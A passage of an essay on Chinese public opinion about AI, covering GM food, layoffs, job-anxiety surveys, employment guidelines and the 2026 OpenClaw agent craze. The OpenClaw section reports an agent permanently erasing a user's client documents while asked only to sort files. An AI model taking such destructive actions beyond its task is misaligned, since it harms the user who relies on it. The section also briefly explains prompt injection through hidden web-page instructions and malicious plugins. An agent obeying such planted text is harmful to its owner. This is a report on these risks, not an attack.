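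The second result, that only 11.7 percent trusted the government, comes from a question about a single statement. Cui asked respondents how they reacted to the Ministry of Agriculture saying that twenty years of commercial planting had produced no convincing evidence of harm. The statement reduced the concerns of 11.7 percent, while 10.9 percent thought the ministry was concealing the truth. The other 77.4 percent said that a lack of evidence today does not rule out finding some later, so caution was still in order. Scientists did a little better. When told that many biologists openly supported GM food, 23.2 percent believed them, while 45.5 percent suspected a conflict of interest.

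The 77.4 percent who chose the cautious answer matter for AI safety because they took seriously a severe harm that has not happened yet, as advocates of caution about AI ask people to do. The question made this easy, since the cautious answer was the only moderate one of the three. But 78.5 percent also considered it reasonable to oppose GM food because of unknown risks that might affect people for generations. Chinese people's calm about AI therefore doesn't come from an inability to imagine slow, invisible and unproven dangers.

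The theory that living through rapid change makes people accept technology does not fit well with the age differences in opposition to GM food. Older Chinese people have seen the most change, but 59 percent of respondents born before 1969 opposed GM food, compared with 18.5 percent of those born after 1990. Older people do seem to have welcomed AI, which they trusted about as much as young people did in Edelman's survey.

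Li and colleagues have a newer and somewhat better sample, and they found no such age gap. They collected 1,020 valid questionnaires from people they stopped in streets, shopping districts and residential areas of Shanghai, Wuhan and Chengdu. The average attitude to GM food was 3.30 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Respondents saw some benefits (4.30) but larger risks (4.73), and they were close to neutral about the regulators (4.09). Hostility has therefore continued after the disputes of the 2010s, even as the area planted with GM crops has grown.

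### Four grounds for resistance, and whether AI shares them

Before GM rice was certified, Chinese shoppers already feared their food and assumed that producers cheated. In 2008 milk powder containing melamine, an industrial chemical, poisoned hundreds of thousands of infants. *Factors Affecting Social Media Users' Emotions Regarding Food Safety Issues* reports that this scandal, along with duck eggs colored with the dye Sudan red, badly damaged consumers' confidence. AI has been involved in scams and car crashes in China, but no AI product has yet harmed families on the scale of the milk powder. If one does, public opinion could change faster than the polls suggest.

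Distrust of regulators made the fear harder to calm. In the survey by Li and colleagues, attitudes to GM food correlated more strongly with trust in regulators (0.44, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with perceived benefits (0.36). AI seems to have an advantage here because many Chinese people, including the parents who bought AI toys, expect the government to keep it safe, but that advantage isn't secure.

 

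Zhang reports that Chinese respondents rated their government's work on food safety higher than people in many other countries rated theirs, but were still wary of GM food. High trust in the state did not make people trust a technology they had their own reasons to doubt.

The campaign against GM food drew on patriotic suspicion of foreigners. Many opponents associated GM seeds with American companies, and one risk Li and colleagues asked about was that other countries would control the seed market and threaten national security. Patriotism favors adopting AI, because Chinese companies make the popular apps and people fear that China will fall behind. People may instead be suspicious of foreigners who warn about AI. But foreign ownership can't have been the only reason people opposed GM food. Dabeinong, a Chinese company, says its technology is in 133 of the 219 approved maize varieties,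 and city residents are still hostile, although they may not know that the technology is Chinese.

The difference in benefits is probably the most important. Insect-resistant rice helps farmers, who spray less, and the companies that sell the seed. Shoppers get the same rice but have something new to worry about. People were more supportive when they could see a benefit to themselves. In Cui and Shoemaker's survey, 46.8 percent supported using GM technology to make medicines such as insulin, four times the share who supported GM food.

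Studies of what consumers would pay support the same conclusion. *Perceived Risk of Genetically Modified Foods Among Residents in Xi'an, China* cites one study in which consumers in Shanxi province would pay 34 percent extra for GM rice rich in folate, a vitamin that pregnant women need. In another study, people in 13 rice-eating provinces wanted a 68 percent discount before they would buy GM rice. The studies differ in place and method, so the exact size of the gap means little, but a visible benefit seems able to persuade people to pay extra for GM rice instead of demanding a discount. AI apps also offer visible benefits, since they are often free and save their users time on the first day.

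These parallels suggest that Chinese acceptance of AI depends on conditions that could change. Even if those conditions changed, AI might not meet the same resistance, because GM food is easier to refuse. A shopper can buy another bottle of oil, but an office worker who refuses AI may lose her job to someone who uses it, so she might keep using a technology she had come to fear. People also eat food and feed it to their children, and many object to GM crops as unnatural, an objection that has less force against software.

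The government also hesitated over GM food, whereas developing AI is settled national policy, so a television host who campaigned against AI today would be attacking that policy. The dispute over GM food took place in the early 2010s, when Chinese social media was freer than it is now.

Another difference is that most scientists were reassuring about GM food, while some leading scientists are warning about AI. The evidence supported the scientists on GM food. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to health than conventional ones. The public's doubts about GM food therefore don't prove that it would listen to scientists' warnings about AI. People who suspected biologists of having a conflict of interest could just as easily suspect AI researchers of exaggerating the power of their own inventions.

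### Lianyungang, 2016

Opposition to GM food stayed mostly online and in shops, but residents of Lianyungang, a port city in Jiangsu province, took to the streets within days of hearing in August 2016 that their city might get a plant for reprocessing used nuclear fuel. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation and the French company Areva planned to start building the plant in 2020, at a cost of 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion).

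Thousands of people began marching on Saturday, August 6, according to *Nuclear processing site suspended* (Cang, 2016), a report in the state-run China Daily. They feared for their health, and NS Energy reports that they also complained that officials were secretive about how they were choosing the site. DW's *Nuclear waste project put on hold* (2016) describes clashes with the police. A resident told Radio Free Asia that people came out in the evenings, after work (*Faced With Protests, China Vows to Halt Planned Nuclear Waste Plant*). On Wednesday, August 10, the police banned unauthorized gatherings and the city suspended its work on the site. Another resident doubted that the government would keep its word.

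The protesters may not have opposed nuclear power itself. In the World Risk Poll three years later, Chinese respondents were more comfortable with it than the world average. In Lianyungang, the danger was tied to a particular site, the neighbors would bear the risk while the whole country got the benefit, and the city government was close enough to pressure and able to back down. A data center could provoke the same reaction if its neighbors feared it, though those living near the ones in Guizhou evidently don't. People who fear losing control of AI have no site to block, and no mayor could end that danger by suspending a project.

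## The layoffs of the 1990s and the fear of being left behind by AI

Protesters in Lianyungang got work on the nuclear site suspended within five days, but workers in China's state factories could not stop the layoffs of the late 1990s, a far bigger upheaval. In Asterisk, Zilan Qian argues that their experience left the country with a lasting belief that nobody can halt a great change, so each person has to adapt before it is too late. She therefore sees much of the apparent enthusiasm for AI as a fear of falling behind.

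If she is right, high poll numbers are a poor guide to how people would react to AI safety concerns. People who use AI because they believe nobody can steer it might find its dangers plausible and still see no point in asking for rules.

### Xiagang

Many Chinese state enterprises, especially in steel and textiles, began losing money once they had to compete in a market. In 1997 the government decided to keep the strategic ones and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. Its slogan was *jianyuan zengxiao* (减员增效), "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". Losing a job this way was called *xiagang* (下岗), literally "stepping down from the post".

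By Qian's figures, more than 24 million people had lost jobs in the state sector by the end of 1999. In nearly every year between 1998 and 2000, employers laid off 7 to 9 million workers. The northeast, the old center of Chinese heavy industry, suffered most. Liaoning province was losing almost 1,700 jobs a day. In Tiexi, a factory district in Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs.

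These workers lost much more than a wage, because their employer, the *danwei* or work unit, had also provided their housing, medical care, pensions and childcare, and their colleagues were their neighbors. The government opened re-employment centers in 1998, gave tax breaks to firms that hired laid-off workers and introduced a minimum income for city residents in 1999. But the funds were too small and often did not reach the workers. One local official embezzled the subsidies of 556 people. Most of the workers were in their forties and fifties, and the foreign companies arriving in China wanted to hire graduates or young migrants from the countryside.

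Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001, and the region's population more than doubled. Qian's argument depends on this contrast, which let people believe that anyone with enough skill and determination could have prospered.

### The last bus

Qian first describes how many people came to believe that only lazy or useless workers had lost their jobs, because individual effort was the easiest explanation when neighbors' fortunes diverged almost overnight. Villagers in Liaoning told the anthropologist Xiang Biao that they looked down on neighbors who had failed to find well-paid work abroad, since others had managed it.

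Officials described the reforms as inevitable, and even sympathetic observers wrote about the closures as if they followed from a law of history. People who believe that a change is unstoppable, and that those it ruins have themselves to blame, will want to act early. Xiang calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses this chance will miss everything. He writes that "every bus is the last bus", so people feel the same fear with each new chance.

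Qian finds the same behavior in later crazes. Around 2000, tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to shout English phrases together. In the late 2010s, millions learned to code. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI, and in 2026, crowds queued to have engineers install OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on its user's devices.

Qian finally argues that people who think refusing AI would ruin them have good reason to tell pollsters they accept it. She cites figures showing that 95 percent are willing to accept AI and 49 percent believe it will replace jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44 percent must have agreed with both. She adds that respondents who call AI beneficial may mean that it benefits the country. The economist Nie Huihua has compared the 1990s layoffs to major surgery without which the patient would have died.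 A person could likewise think the country needs AI while expecting to lose their own job to it.

The argument is plausible, but some of its steps have little evidence to support them. Xiang's villagers were talking about migration, and fierce competition for university places could create a fear of missing out even without layoffs. Some laid-off workers also refused to accept their fate. In 2002 tens of thousands marched in the northeastern cities of Liaoyang and Daqing, and a court later imprisoned two of the Liaoyang organizers. People may have learned from this that protest is dangerous, rather than that change is inevitable. Those who hold back out of caution may speak up once it is safe.

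### How many people fear for their jobs

The largest recent survey on AI and work in China comes from the internet company Tencent and Fudan University in Shanghai. According to Quasa's *调查：人们更怕会用AI的人，焦虑相差7.7个百分点* (2026), the survey ran online in two rounds, in April and July 2026, and collected 27,115 valid responses. The headline figures, published that August, come from the 6,691 people who took part in both rounds.

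*AI进入职场，真正要面对的可能不是机器* (Zhuang 庄, 2026), a sociologist's commentary on the results, reports that 54.3 percent of these respondents felt uneasy that, in the survey's wording, "AI can complete the core tasks" of their work, and 62.0 percent worried that people who were better at using AI would replace them. The second fear is very close to Xiang's image of the last bus, since the danger comes from the people who got on first.

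S&P Global, an American financial data company, surveyed 1,000 Chinese internet users and found that 47 percent agreed strongly or somewhat with the statement "I am afraid that Artificial Intelligence (AI) could someday eliminate my job." The company published the result in *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* in June 2026 but had collected the Chinese answers a year earlier.

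| Survey | Fieldwork | What respondents said | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | June 2025 | Afraid that AI could someday eliminate their job | 47 |
| Tencent and Fudan | April and July 2026 | Uneasy that AI can do the core tasks of their work | 54.3 |
| Tencent and Fudan | April and July 2026 | Worried that people better at using AI will replace them | 62.0 |
| People's Daily, young people | 2025 | Concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology" | 71.6 |
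| Tencent Research Institute | September 2025 | Worried that their professional skills will lose value | Nearly 80 |

The last two rows come from ChinaTalk.

The results vary mostly because the questions cover different harms. A translator kept on at lower pay has seen her skills lose value but still has a job, so far more people can expect their skills to lose value than can expect to lose their jobs. The People's Daily item combines two worries, and a graduate who merely wants a good job would agree with it even if she had never thought about AI.

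Small changes of wording also alter the meaning. Liu's report for the China News Service, *AI会不会抢走工作？* (刘, 2026), describes the 54.3 percent as people worried about AI taking their jobs. But a civil servant who is quite sure that nobody will dismiss her may still find it unsettling that a chatbot can write her reports.

Timing probably matters too. By the first half of 2026, China had more than 700 million generative AI users, according to official figures in *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. Fear for jobs may well have risen between the S&P and Tencent surveys, but comparing them can't confirm this because they used different questions and samples.

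The 7.7-point gap in the Tencent and Fudan survey is more trustworthy than any comparison between surveys, because the same people answered both questions. It still calls for some caution, because Tencent sells AI products and would like everyone to learn to use AI, so a finding that people fear colleagues who use it well suits the company. In the same survey, 74.2 percent said that learning to use AI would make them more competitive at work.

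### Fear or satisfaction

Qian's account and the explanation that people are simply satisfied with AI both predict high acceptance, so more polls about acceptance can't distinguish between them. The two explanations differ in who they predict will be afraid.

People in China are not more worried about their jobs than people in countries without that history of layoffs, which counts against the idea that the layoffs left a special fear behind. In S&P's survey, 68 percent of Indians and 67 percent of South Koreans were afraid that AI could eliminate their jobs, about 20 points more than in China, where the figure was close to the American 45 percent. Indians and South Koreans are also nearly as excited about AI as the Chinese. Qian could fairly reply that the relevant fear is of falling behind other people, which S&P did not ask about. But without data on the same question from India or the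 United States, we can't tell whether China's 62 percent is high.

The answers by age fit Qian's view better. Among respondents aged 55 and over, 55 percent of Chinese feared for their jobs, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Young Chinese were calmer than young Americans. Among those aged 18 to 24, 9 percent strongly agreed with the statement in China and 22 percent in the United States. Someone who was 55 in 2025 was 28 in 1998 and may well have watched a factory close. In Edelman's survey, this generation trusted AI about as much as the young did. So the people who remember the layoffs seem to combine high trust with more fear, as Qian would predict.

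This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. A sample of 1,000 may include only one or two hundred people over 55. Many Chinese women have retired by that age, and it is unclear what a retired person means when she says AI could eliminate her job. Older South Koreans were even more afraid, at 67 percent. South Korea also had mass layoffs, after the financial crisis of 1997, but its older people were no more afraid than the rest of the country, so the comparison doesn't clearly support Qian's case.

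In the Tencent and Fudan survey, skilled AI users were more anxious than beginners, scoring 71.3 on an index of personal anxiety compared with 60.5. If acceptance came from satisfaction, they should have been the calmest. They were also far more confident that they could adapt, scoring 84.8 compared with 64.5. Zhuang argues that frequent users see more clearly which of their skills AI is making worthless and how a competitor could use it, an explanation that does not depend on the layoffs of the 1990s. Skilled users are probably also more likely to have the desk jobs that AI threatens.

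A Hong Kong study found the reverse. Christine Huang Yi-hui and her team at City University of Hong Kong ran three rounds of an online survey between February 2025 and July 2026. HK01's *城大調查：港人用AI意願上升 逾半憂工作遭代 醫療傾向醫生主導* reports that people who understood AI tools and could judge their output were less afraid of being replaced, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and income. Across the three rounds, the share of respondents willing to use AI rose from 67.4 to 77.5 percent, while the share who worried about AI replacing them stayed level and was 53.7 percent in the last round.

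Hong Kong therefore has the combination Qian describes, growing acceptance alongside persistent fear, without having gone through *xiagang*. The comparison is imperfect because Hong Kong lost most of its own factory work when investors moved production to the Pearl River Delta. But the simplest reading is that people anywhere can like a tool and worry about what it will do to their careers. Fear is clearly part of Chinese acceptance of AI, but it remains a reasonable guess that the layoffs caused that fear.

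A better test would compare Liaoning with Guangdong, the province that contains the Pearl River Delta. If good experiences of change explain acceptance, people in Guangdong should be keener on AI. If Qian is right, people in Liaoning should be about as keen as those in Guangdong, but more afraid. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it might not satisfy Qian, since she thinks the mentality has spread across the country.

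A more direct survey question would ask people whether they would still use AI if their colleagues didn't. Satisfied users would say yes, while those who use it only for fear of being left behind would say no. The answer also bears on safety. Suppose Lin, the accountant in Chengdu, spends her evenings learning AI tools only because everyone else in her office does. A rule that slowed the rollout for the whole office would free her evenings, and she might welcome it even though she tells pollsters that she accepts AI. Fear of falling behind other countries has the opposite effect, because Chinese rules can't slow down the Americans. A person with both fears could want slower adoption at work and faster development in China's laboratories.

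### Who is anxious, and where they can complain

Job fears are very unevenly distributed. ChinaTalk's 2026 article on AI politics, which drew on interviews with specialists and many ordinary people, found that young people starting or seeking office careers were especially exposed. Chinese households spend 17.1 percent of their income on education, the highest share in the world, largely in the hope of a good desk job. Interviewees described bosses pushing AI on their staff and employees panicking. A Chinese developer released a tool called colleague.skill, which promises to "distill" coworkers so that they stay useful after AI has replaced them.

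State employees have less to fear. Perhaps 50 million people are on some kind of government-funded payroll, and those whose posts belong to the official headcount system, *bianzhi* (编制), have almost complete job security. Some of them use AI eagerly. A former organizer for the Communist Youth League said that by the end of 2025 DeepSeek was writing more than 80 percent of the speeches and meeting summaries. The investor Bob Chen told ChinaTalk that such posts are still hard to automate because most of the work is managing relationships with citizens and other officials.

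Private-sector workers who feel threatened have few places to turn for help. China has around 300 million union members, but every legal union belongs to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Party controls. Company unions often function as part of the personnel department. When workers tried to organize independently in Shenzhen in 2018, the authorities jailed people. The federation also has to support the national policy of adopting AI, so it has little room to oppose particular uses of the technology.

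The courts are more helpful, at least to individual workers. Zhejiang Daily's *人工智能对就业的新一轮冲击调查* (2026) describes a 35-year-old man in Hangzhou, whom it calls Xiao Zhou, who checked and corrected the output of an AI model. Two years later the company decided the model could do the checking itself, demoted him and cut his monthly pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan. He did not agree, and the company dismissed him in January 2025. In April 2026 an appeal court ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him more than 260,000 yuan. The judge said companies may use AI to cut costs but workers should share in the gains.

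Wu Weibin, a 39-year-old actor in the same article, resembles the people Qian's essay describes. He had appeared in more than a hundred short online dramas in two and a half years when AI-generated dramas flooded the market in early 2026 and his work dried up. He is now teaching himself to make AI films because, he says, he is powerless to resist and can only join in. In a poll he would probably count as a willing user of AI. He was a child during the layoffs, and losing his own work to AI would have been enough on its own to teach him this attitude.

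### Driverless taxis in Wuhan

Taxi drivers cannot join in the way Wu did, and in the summer of 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan, in central China, asked the authorities to limit driverless taxis, complaining that they took work from people at the bottom of society. The internet company Baidu was running several hundred of them in the city under the name Apollo Go, and discounts made many of the rides far cheaper than an ordinary taxi. In early July one of Baidu's cars hit a pedestrian, who according to Baidu had crossed against the light, and the dispute became a leading topic on Chinese social media. The city kept the cars on the road.

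The dispute is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in China have learned to respond to change only by improving themselves. An accountant who is afraid of AI can take a course, but no course would let a driver compete with a driverless car. The obvious remaining step for drivers is to ask someone to slow the spread of these cars.

Many people also turn to driving after losing other work. State media call flexible employment, which includes platform jobs and freelancing, an "umbrella of reassurance", according to Sinification, a newsletter on Chinese policy debates. Around 320 million people were expected to be in such work in 2026. If driving is automated, office workers who lose their jobs to AI will not be able to fall back on it.

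The anger in Wuhan was mainly about livelihoods. The collision drew attention, but little of the anger was about losing control of AI. The episode is limited evidence of public opinion, since it shows only that drivers objected and many people online took an interest, while passengers kept booking the cheap rides.

### The guidelines of October 2026

Two years later, on October 23, 2026, the central government published guidelines on AI and employment from the General Office of the State Council. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* counts 18 tasks in six areas, from training to social security. The General Office tells local governments, in Sinification's translation, to "exercise prudence over the scope, intensity and pace of AI deployment" in labor-intensive industries.

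The State Council wants AI to be used first in dangerous jobs and in those that employers cannot fill, according to IT之家's *国务院办公厅：积极增强人工智能创造就业机会等正面效应*, which quotes the Chinese text of the guidelines at length. The guidelines encourage companies to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them find other positions. Some AI projects that could eliminate many jobs will first need an assessment of the risk to employment. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, specifies that this applies in areas where companies already need official permission to operate.

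Sinification considers it new for a body with this much authority to call so unequivocally for slowing adoption. The buffer period is meant to begin before workers lose their jobs, whereas the government of the 1990s mostly dealt with them afterward.

However, the guidelines set no general obligations or fixed deadlines for companies, according to EFE. They also urge universities to expand AI programs "at an exceptional pace", and officials see slower adoption in some industries mainly as a way to gain time for retraining. Many of the economists Sinification surveyed doubt that the money for retraining exists. People who have tried the new jobs the state recommends, such as labeling data for AI models, complain online of low pay and repetitive work.

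Public anxiety probably contributed to the guidelines, but it was not the only pressure. The labor ministry had promised in January to issue a document on AI and jobs (Li, 2026, *New policies seek to boost employment*), so the document cannot have been a reaction to the American extinction warnings of September. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who were not students was 18 percent that September, according to *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. Economist Huang Yiping of Peking University has also warned that if AI pushes down wages, people will buy less, and struggling companies will then replace still more workers with AI.

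Job losses motivate policy more readily than the risk of people losing control of AI. Officials can count job losses every month, but have no such figure for the chance of losing control. They also remember what happened when millions of people lost their work at once. The guidelines place job losses from AI under the state's existing system for preventing mass unemployment, which suggests that the drafters were thinking about public order.

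The call for prudence also applies only to where companies use AI. None of the 18 tasks involves slowing the development of more capable models, and a country could keep AI out of its garment factories for a decade while its research advanced quickly. The guidelines do show that Beijing will discuss the speed of AI when the harm is familiar enough. But even for jobs, the call for prudence has no number or date attached, while the AI+ plan sets officials numerical targets with deadlines. A local official who has to choose between them will probably find the targets easier to act on.

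## The 2026 rush to install OpenClaw and the official warnings

In March 2026, many people in China faced a more concrete choice about AI than how to answer a poll. They had to decide whether to give OpenClaw, an AI program that crowds queued to get, control of their own computers, and whether to keep it installed after the government had warned them about it.

### What OpenClaw does

OpenClaw is an AI agent, software that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, with code that anyone can read and change. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) explains that OpenClaw works with a separate AI model and isn't one itself. The user picks a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw gives it a way to split a goal into smaller tasks, connections to other software and a memory of what it has done. OpenClaw usually runs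 on the user's own computer, where it can read and send email, manage a calendar and delete files. Its logo is a red lobster, so Chinese users call running it "raising a lobster".

Agents are risky because of the same access that makes them useful. A chatbot that misunderstands a request gives a bad answer, which the user can ignore, but an agent acts on the misunderstanding. A Shanghai consultant named Luo asked QClaw, Tencent's tool for running OpenClaw through the messaging app WeChat, to sort his files into two folders. It permanently erased dozens of documents, including client reports, according to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* (2026). Such accidents are more likely in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time.

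Strangers can also exploit the agent's access. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them as if they came from its owner. Attackers can also use plugins, which give the agent new abilities. The security firm Snyk found critical flaws in 13 percent of the plugins on two popular sites. HK01's *OpenClaw爆紅迅速幻滅？*, a Hong Kong news report, cites a scan that found more than 100,000 copies worldwide that their owners had left accessible to anyone on the internet without a password.

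### Promotion and warnings

The first official warning came on February 5, before the rush, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said it had found people running OpenClaw with weak security settings. The Business Times' *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* notes that the warning was not a ban, and that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were already renting out servers to run the program.

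On Friday, March 6, nearly 1,000 people took their laptops to Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where engineers installed OpenClaw for free. Thorbecke's *China's AI lobster craze comes with claws* quotes a retired aviation engineer who had come to "keep up with the times" and mentions a fourth-grader who wanted help with his homework. Asterisk calls OpenClaw the "last bus" of 2026, a description that fits the engineer's answer better than the boy's. At a later event, a woman told TechCentral that she hoped to start a side business in her retirement (*OpenClaw fever grips China*). Jan Wuppermann, an executive at the technology company NTT Data, told Gordon about an accepting but not very enthusiastic attitude he often meets among Chinese friends: "It's there anyway, I may as well use it."

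The companies had their own reasons to draw a crowd, since they sell computing power and agents use far more of it than chatbots do. The queues outside their free events were partly a result of their advertising. Tencent, MiniMax and Moonshot soon had their own versions of OpenClaw. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, offered grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to one-person companies, and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses in robotics and industry.

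On March 10, the national cyber emergency center, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile", in China Daily's (2026) translation. It also warned of hidden instructions in web pages, misread commands that delete important data, malicious plugins, and known flaws in the program. The rush continued the next day, when people queued for OpenClaw at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing.

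A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, published a "safe lobster farming manual". It covered much the same dangers and added that criminals could use a hijacked agent to spread false information. It advised users to limit the agent's permissions, check where plugins come from, encrypt sensitive data and keep the agent in an isolated part of the computer. According to UDN's *OpenClaw爆紅 陸國安部發布「龍蝦」安全養殖手冊*, the manual described the lobster as a "digital employee" rather than a digital pet, and encouraged people to use it in a safe and controlled way. On March 22 CNCERT and an industry association published separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026).

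Some workplaces were stricter. The Wire China reports that regulators banned employees of government agencies and state-owned enterprises from deploying OpenClaw, although an employee at one agency told Reuters that managers had only discouraged it. A college in Zhuhai ordered staff and students to remove the program "immediately and completely", while Anhui Normal University advised them to avoid it unless they really needed it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Làn sóng gỡ bỏ OpenClaw tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report that draws on the South China Morning Post. People who removed OpenClaw under such orders were obeying an employer or a college, so the removals are weak evidence of what they think of the risk.

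TC260, the committee that writes most of China's technical standards on cybersecurity and AI safety, then turned the warnings into a draft practice guide for users, covering installation, settings, daily use and removal, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. On July 1 TC260 released a practice guideline for agents in general (USITO, *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*).

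None of these national bodies told the general public to stop using OpenClaw, and local governments kept promoting it. Beijing wanted people to use agents with basic precautions, such as setting a password, so the warnings and the promotion were largely compatible. But the public's response to the warnings is hard to judge, because someone who followed the official guidance exactly would still be using OpenClaw.

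### How far the warnings spread

The warnings reached a large audience. The phrase "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views on Xiaohongshu, a social network also known as RedNote, and readers forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's alert more than 100,000 times on WeChat, according to AI Safety in China. The number of forwards is more impressive because people forward an article when they think someone else should see it, while a view may last only a second and one person can view a post several times.

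Even so, neither number shows how many of these people had OpenClaw. Swissinfo's *China advierte de riesgos de seguridad del popular agente de IA OpenClaw* gives an official estimate from March of about 23,000 active copies in China, out of more than 200,000 worldwide. Zhou Hongyi, whose company 360 sells security software, said that China had over 40 percent of 150,000 exposed "assets", or at least 60,000. Both counts miss computers that outsiders can't see, so the true number was surely higher. But if they are even roughly right, most of the people who read about the manual didn't have OpenClaw. Some of them were probably worried about a relative's laptop, and others must have been amused that spies were giving advice about lobsters.

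The same figures put the craze itself in proportion, since 60,000 is fewer than one in ten thousand of China's generative AI users.

### What users did next

CNCERT's alert seems to have been one reason some people removed OpenClaw. UDN's *OpenClaw隱患多難刪除 大陸業者趁機推出付費卸載* reports that users began uninstalling the program after the announcement and found it hard to delete completely. A Shanghai business promptly offered to remove it remotely for 199 yuan. Another seller charged 299 yuan to install it and 199 to remove it, and people joked online about paying the same shop 498 yuan to do both. By March 12, how to uninstall OpenClaw completely had become a trending search, according to a commentary by the state broadcaster CCTV that appears in HK01's *OpenClaw｜熱炒到卸載僅數日如過山車 央媒提醒「做技術的主人」*.

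An advertisement shows only that a seller hopes for customers, and nobody has published the number of sales. Anyone who did pay for a removal that promised no traces was probably afraid of what the program might leave behind, because someone who was just bored with it or tired of its running costs could have switched it off.

Boredom and cost were probably more common reasons for giving up, though. On March 11, a day after the alert, gywb.cn (2026) carried a CCTV text saying that most ordinary people couldn't manage the installation, and that those who did would soon stop using the program. CCTV was trying to discourage the craze, so it had a motive to say this. A Xiaohongshu post titled "Goodbye OpenClaw" complained of spending tens or hundreds of yuan on useless data. Luo, the consultant, gave up because he had lost his files. He said he would never let AI touch his work computer again,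 which went further than anything the ministry had asked for.

By September the craze was over. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes the decline largely to the difficulty of the software and the price of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for use. The Chinese technology site ifeng gave similar reasons in July and added that Chinese companies now had agents that were easier to use (*可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零*, 2026). Neither article mentions the warnings as a cause. People who switched to a Chinese agent may still have faced most of the risk, since the tool that erased Luo's documents was Tencent's.

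The usage figures are weak evidence that the official warnings reduced use in China. *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that weekly downloads from npm, a public library of software packages, peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March and later fell back to their level before the craze. The peak came between CNCERT's alert and the security ministry's manual, but the figures cover the whole world. If China had about a ninth of all copies, as the official estimate implies, losing every Chinese user would have reduced downloads only modestly. Downloads also include updates. OpenClaw had been issuing a new stable version about every two days, then issued none for nearly seven weeks before the end of August, which would have lowered the count even if every user had stayed. ifeng's evidence is even weaker because it comes from Google searches, and Google's search engine is blocked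 in mainland China.

By contrast, figures for China alone show an increase, but they cover every kind of AI. Chinese use of AI models rose from 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion in March, according to the National Data Administration. Much of that growth may have come before the alert. Still, the increase makes it unlikely that a few weeks of alarming news about OpenClaw put people off AI in general.

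There is almost no evidence on whether people changed their settings, which is mainly what the agencies were asking them to do. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences told users in a checklist to close OpenClaw's network port to outsiders and set a password of at least 32 characters (UCAS, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*), but how many did so is unknown.

### Practical caution and loss of control

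People evidently found some of the dangers plausible, which is the least that receptiveness requires. These dangers were familiar ones, such as theft, fraud and lost work, and victims were describing them online. Luo could stop the agent by closing his laptop, so his accident was not a loss of control. Experience with a disobedient agent might make loss of control easier to imagine, or it might equally teach people that AI is clumsy and make loss of control seem more remote. Nobody appears to have asked OpenClaw users which effect it had on them.

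The officials' own concerns were also mostly practical. After the craze, TC260 published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 threats, mainly ones such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use. The report also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets these proposals as showing some concern about loss of control. The report is evidence about the committee's experts, though, while the manual that the public shared was about passwords and plugins.

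Forwarding a warning does not show support for a requirement, and most users faced no requirement to support or oppose. The question of accepting slower development never came up. The CCTV text did urge people to wait, quoting the engineer and Alibaba Cloud founder Wang Jian, who expected OpenClaw to become cheap and widespread very soon. But this was advice to consumers to wait for a better and cheaper product, and it assumed that development would continue at full speed.

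Chinese cloud companies could probably determine whether the warnings changed behavior. They know how many customers were running OpenClaw each day, so they could compare usage in the weeks before and after March 10 with usage abroad over the same weeks. Customers abroad had much the same software and faced the same flaws, but did not see the Chinese alerts. Prices would complicate the comparison, since the AI company Zhipu raised the price of its OpenClaw model by 20 percent in mid-March.

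Changes in security settings would be better evidence of the warnings' effect than users quitting, because high bills might make people quit but wouldn't lead them to set a password. The number of protected copies matters more than the percentage. Suppose 30,000 of 100,000 Chinese copies had a password before the alert, and a month later 30,000 of 50,000 did. The protected share would have doubled from 30 to 60 percent, but possibly only because careless users had left. If the number of protected copies had instead risen to 42,000, at least 12,000 of them would have to be new installations or existing copies that had gained a password. Researchers would then need to exclude copies that the software or the cloud company had protected automatically. Outsiders could do part of this work without the companies' help by repeating the scans that originally found the unprotected copies.

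## What students at two elite universities said about extinction and regulation

The dangers that OpenClaw users met, such as erased files and stolen passwords, are a long way from human extinction, and very few surveys in China have asked about extinction at all. The fullest one that did is from April 2024, when Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious in the country. Only 17.3 percent of them agreed that AI could threaten the human race, but 85.3 percent wanted the government to regulate it. (The summary at the top of the published article has lost some digits and gives the second figure as 31 percent.)

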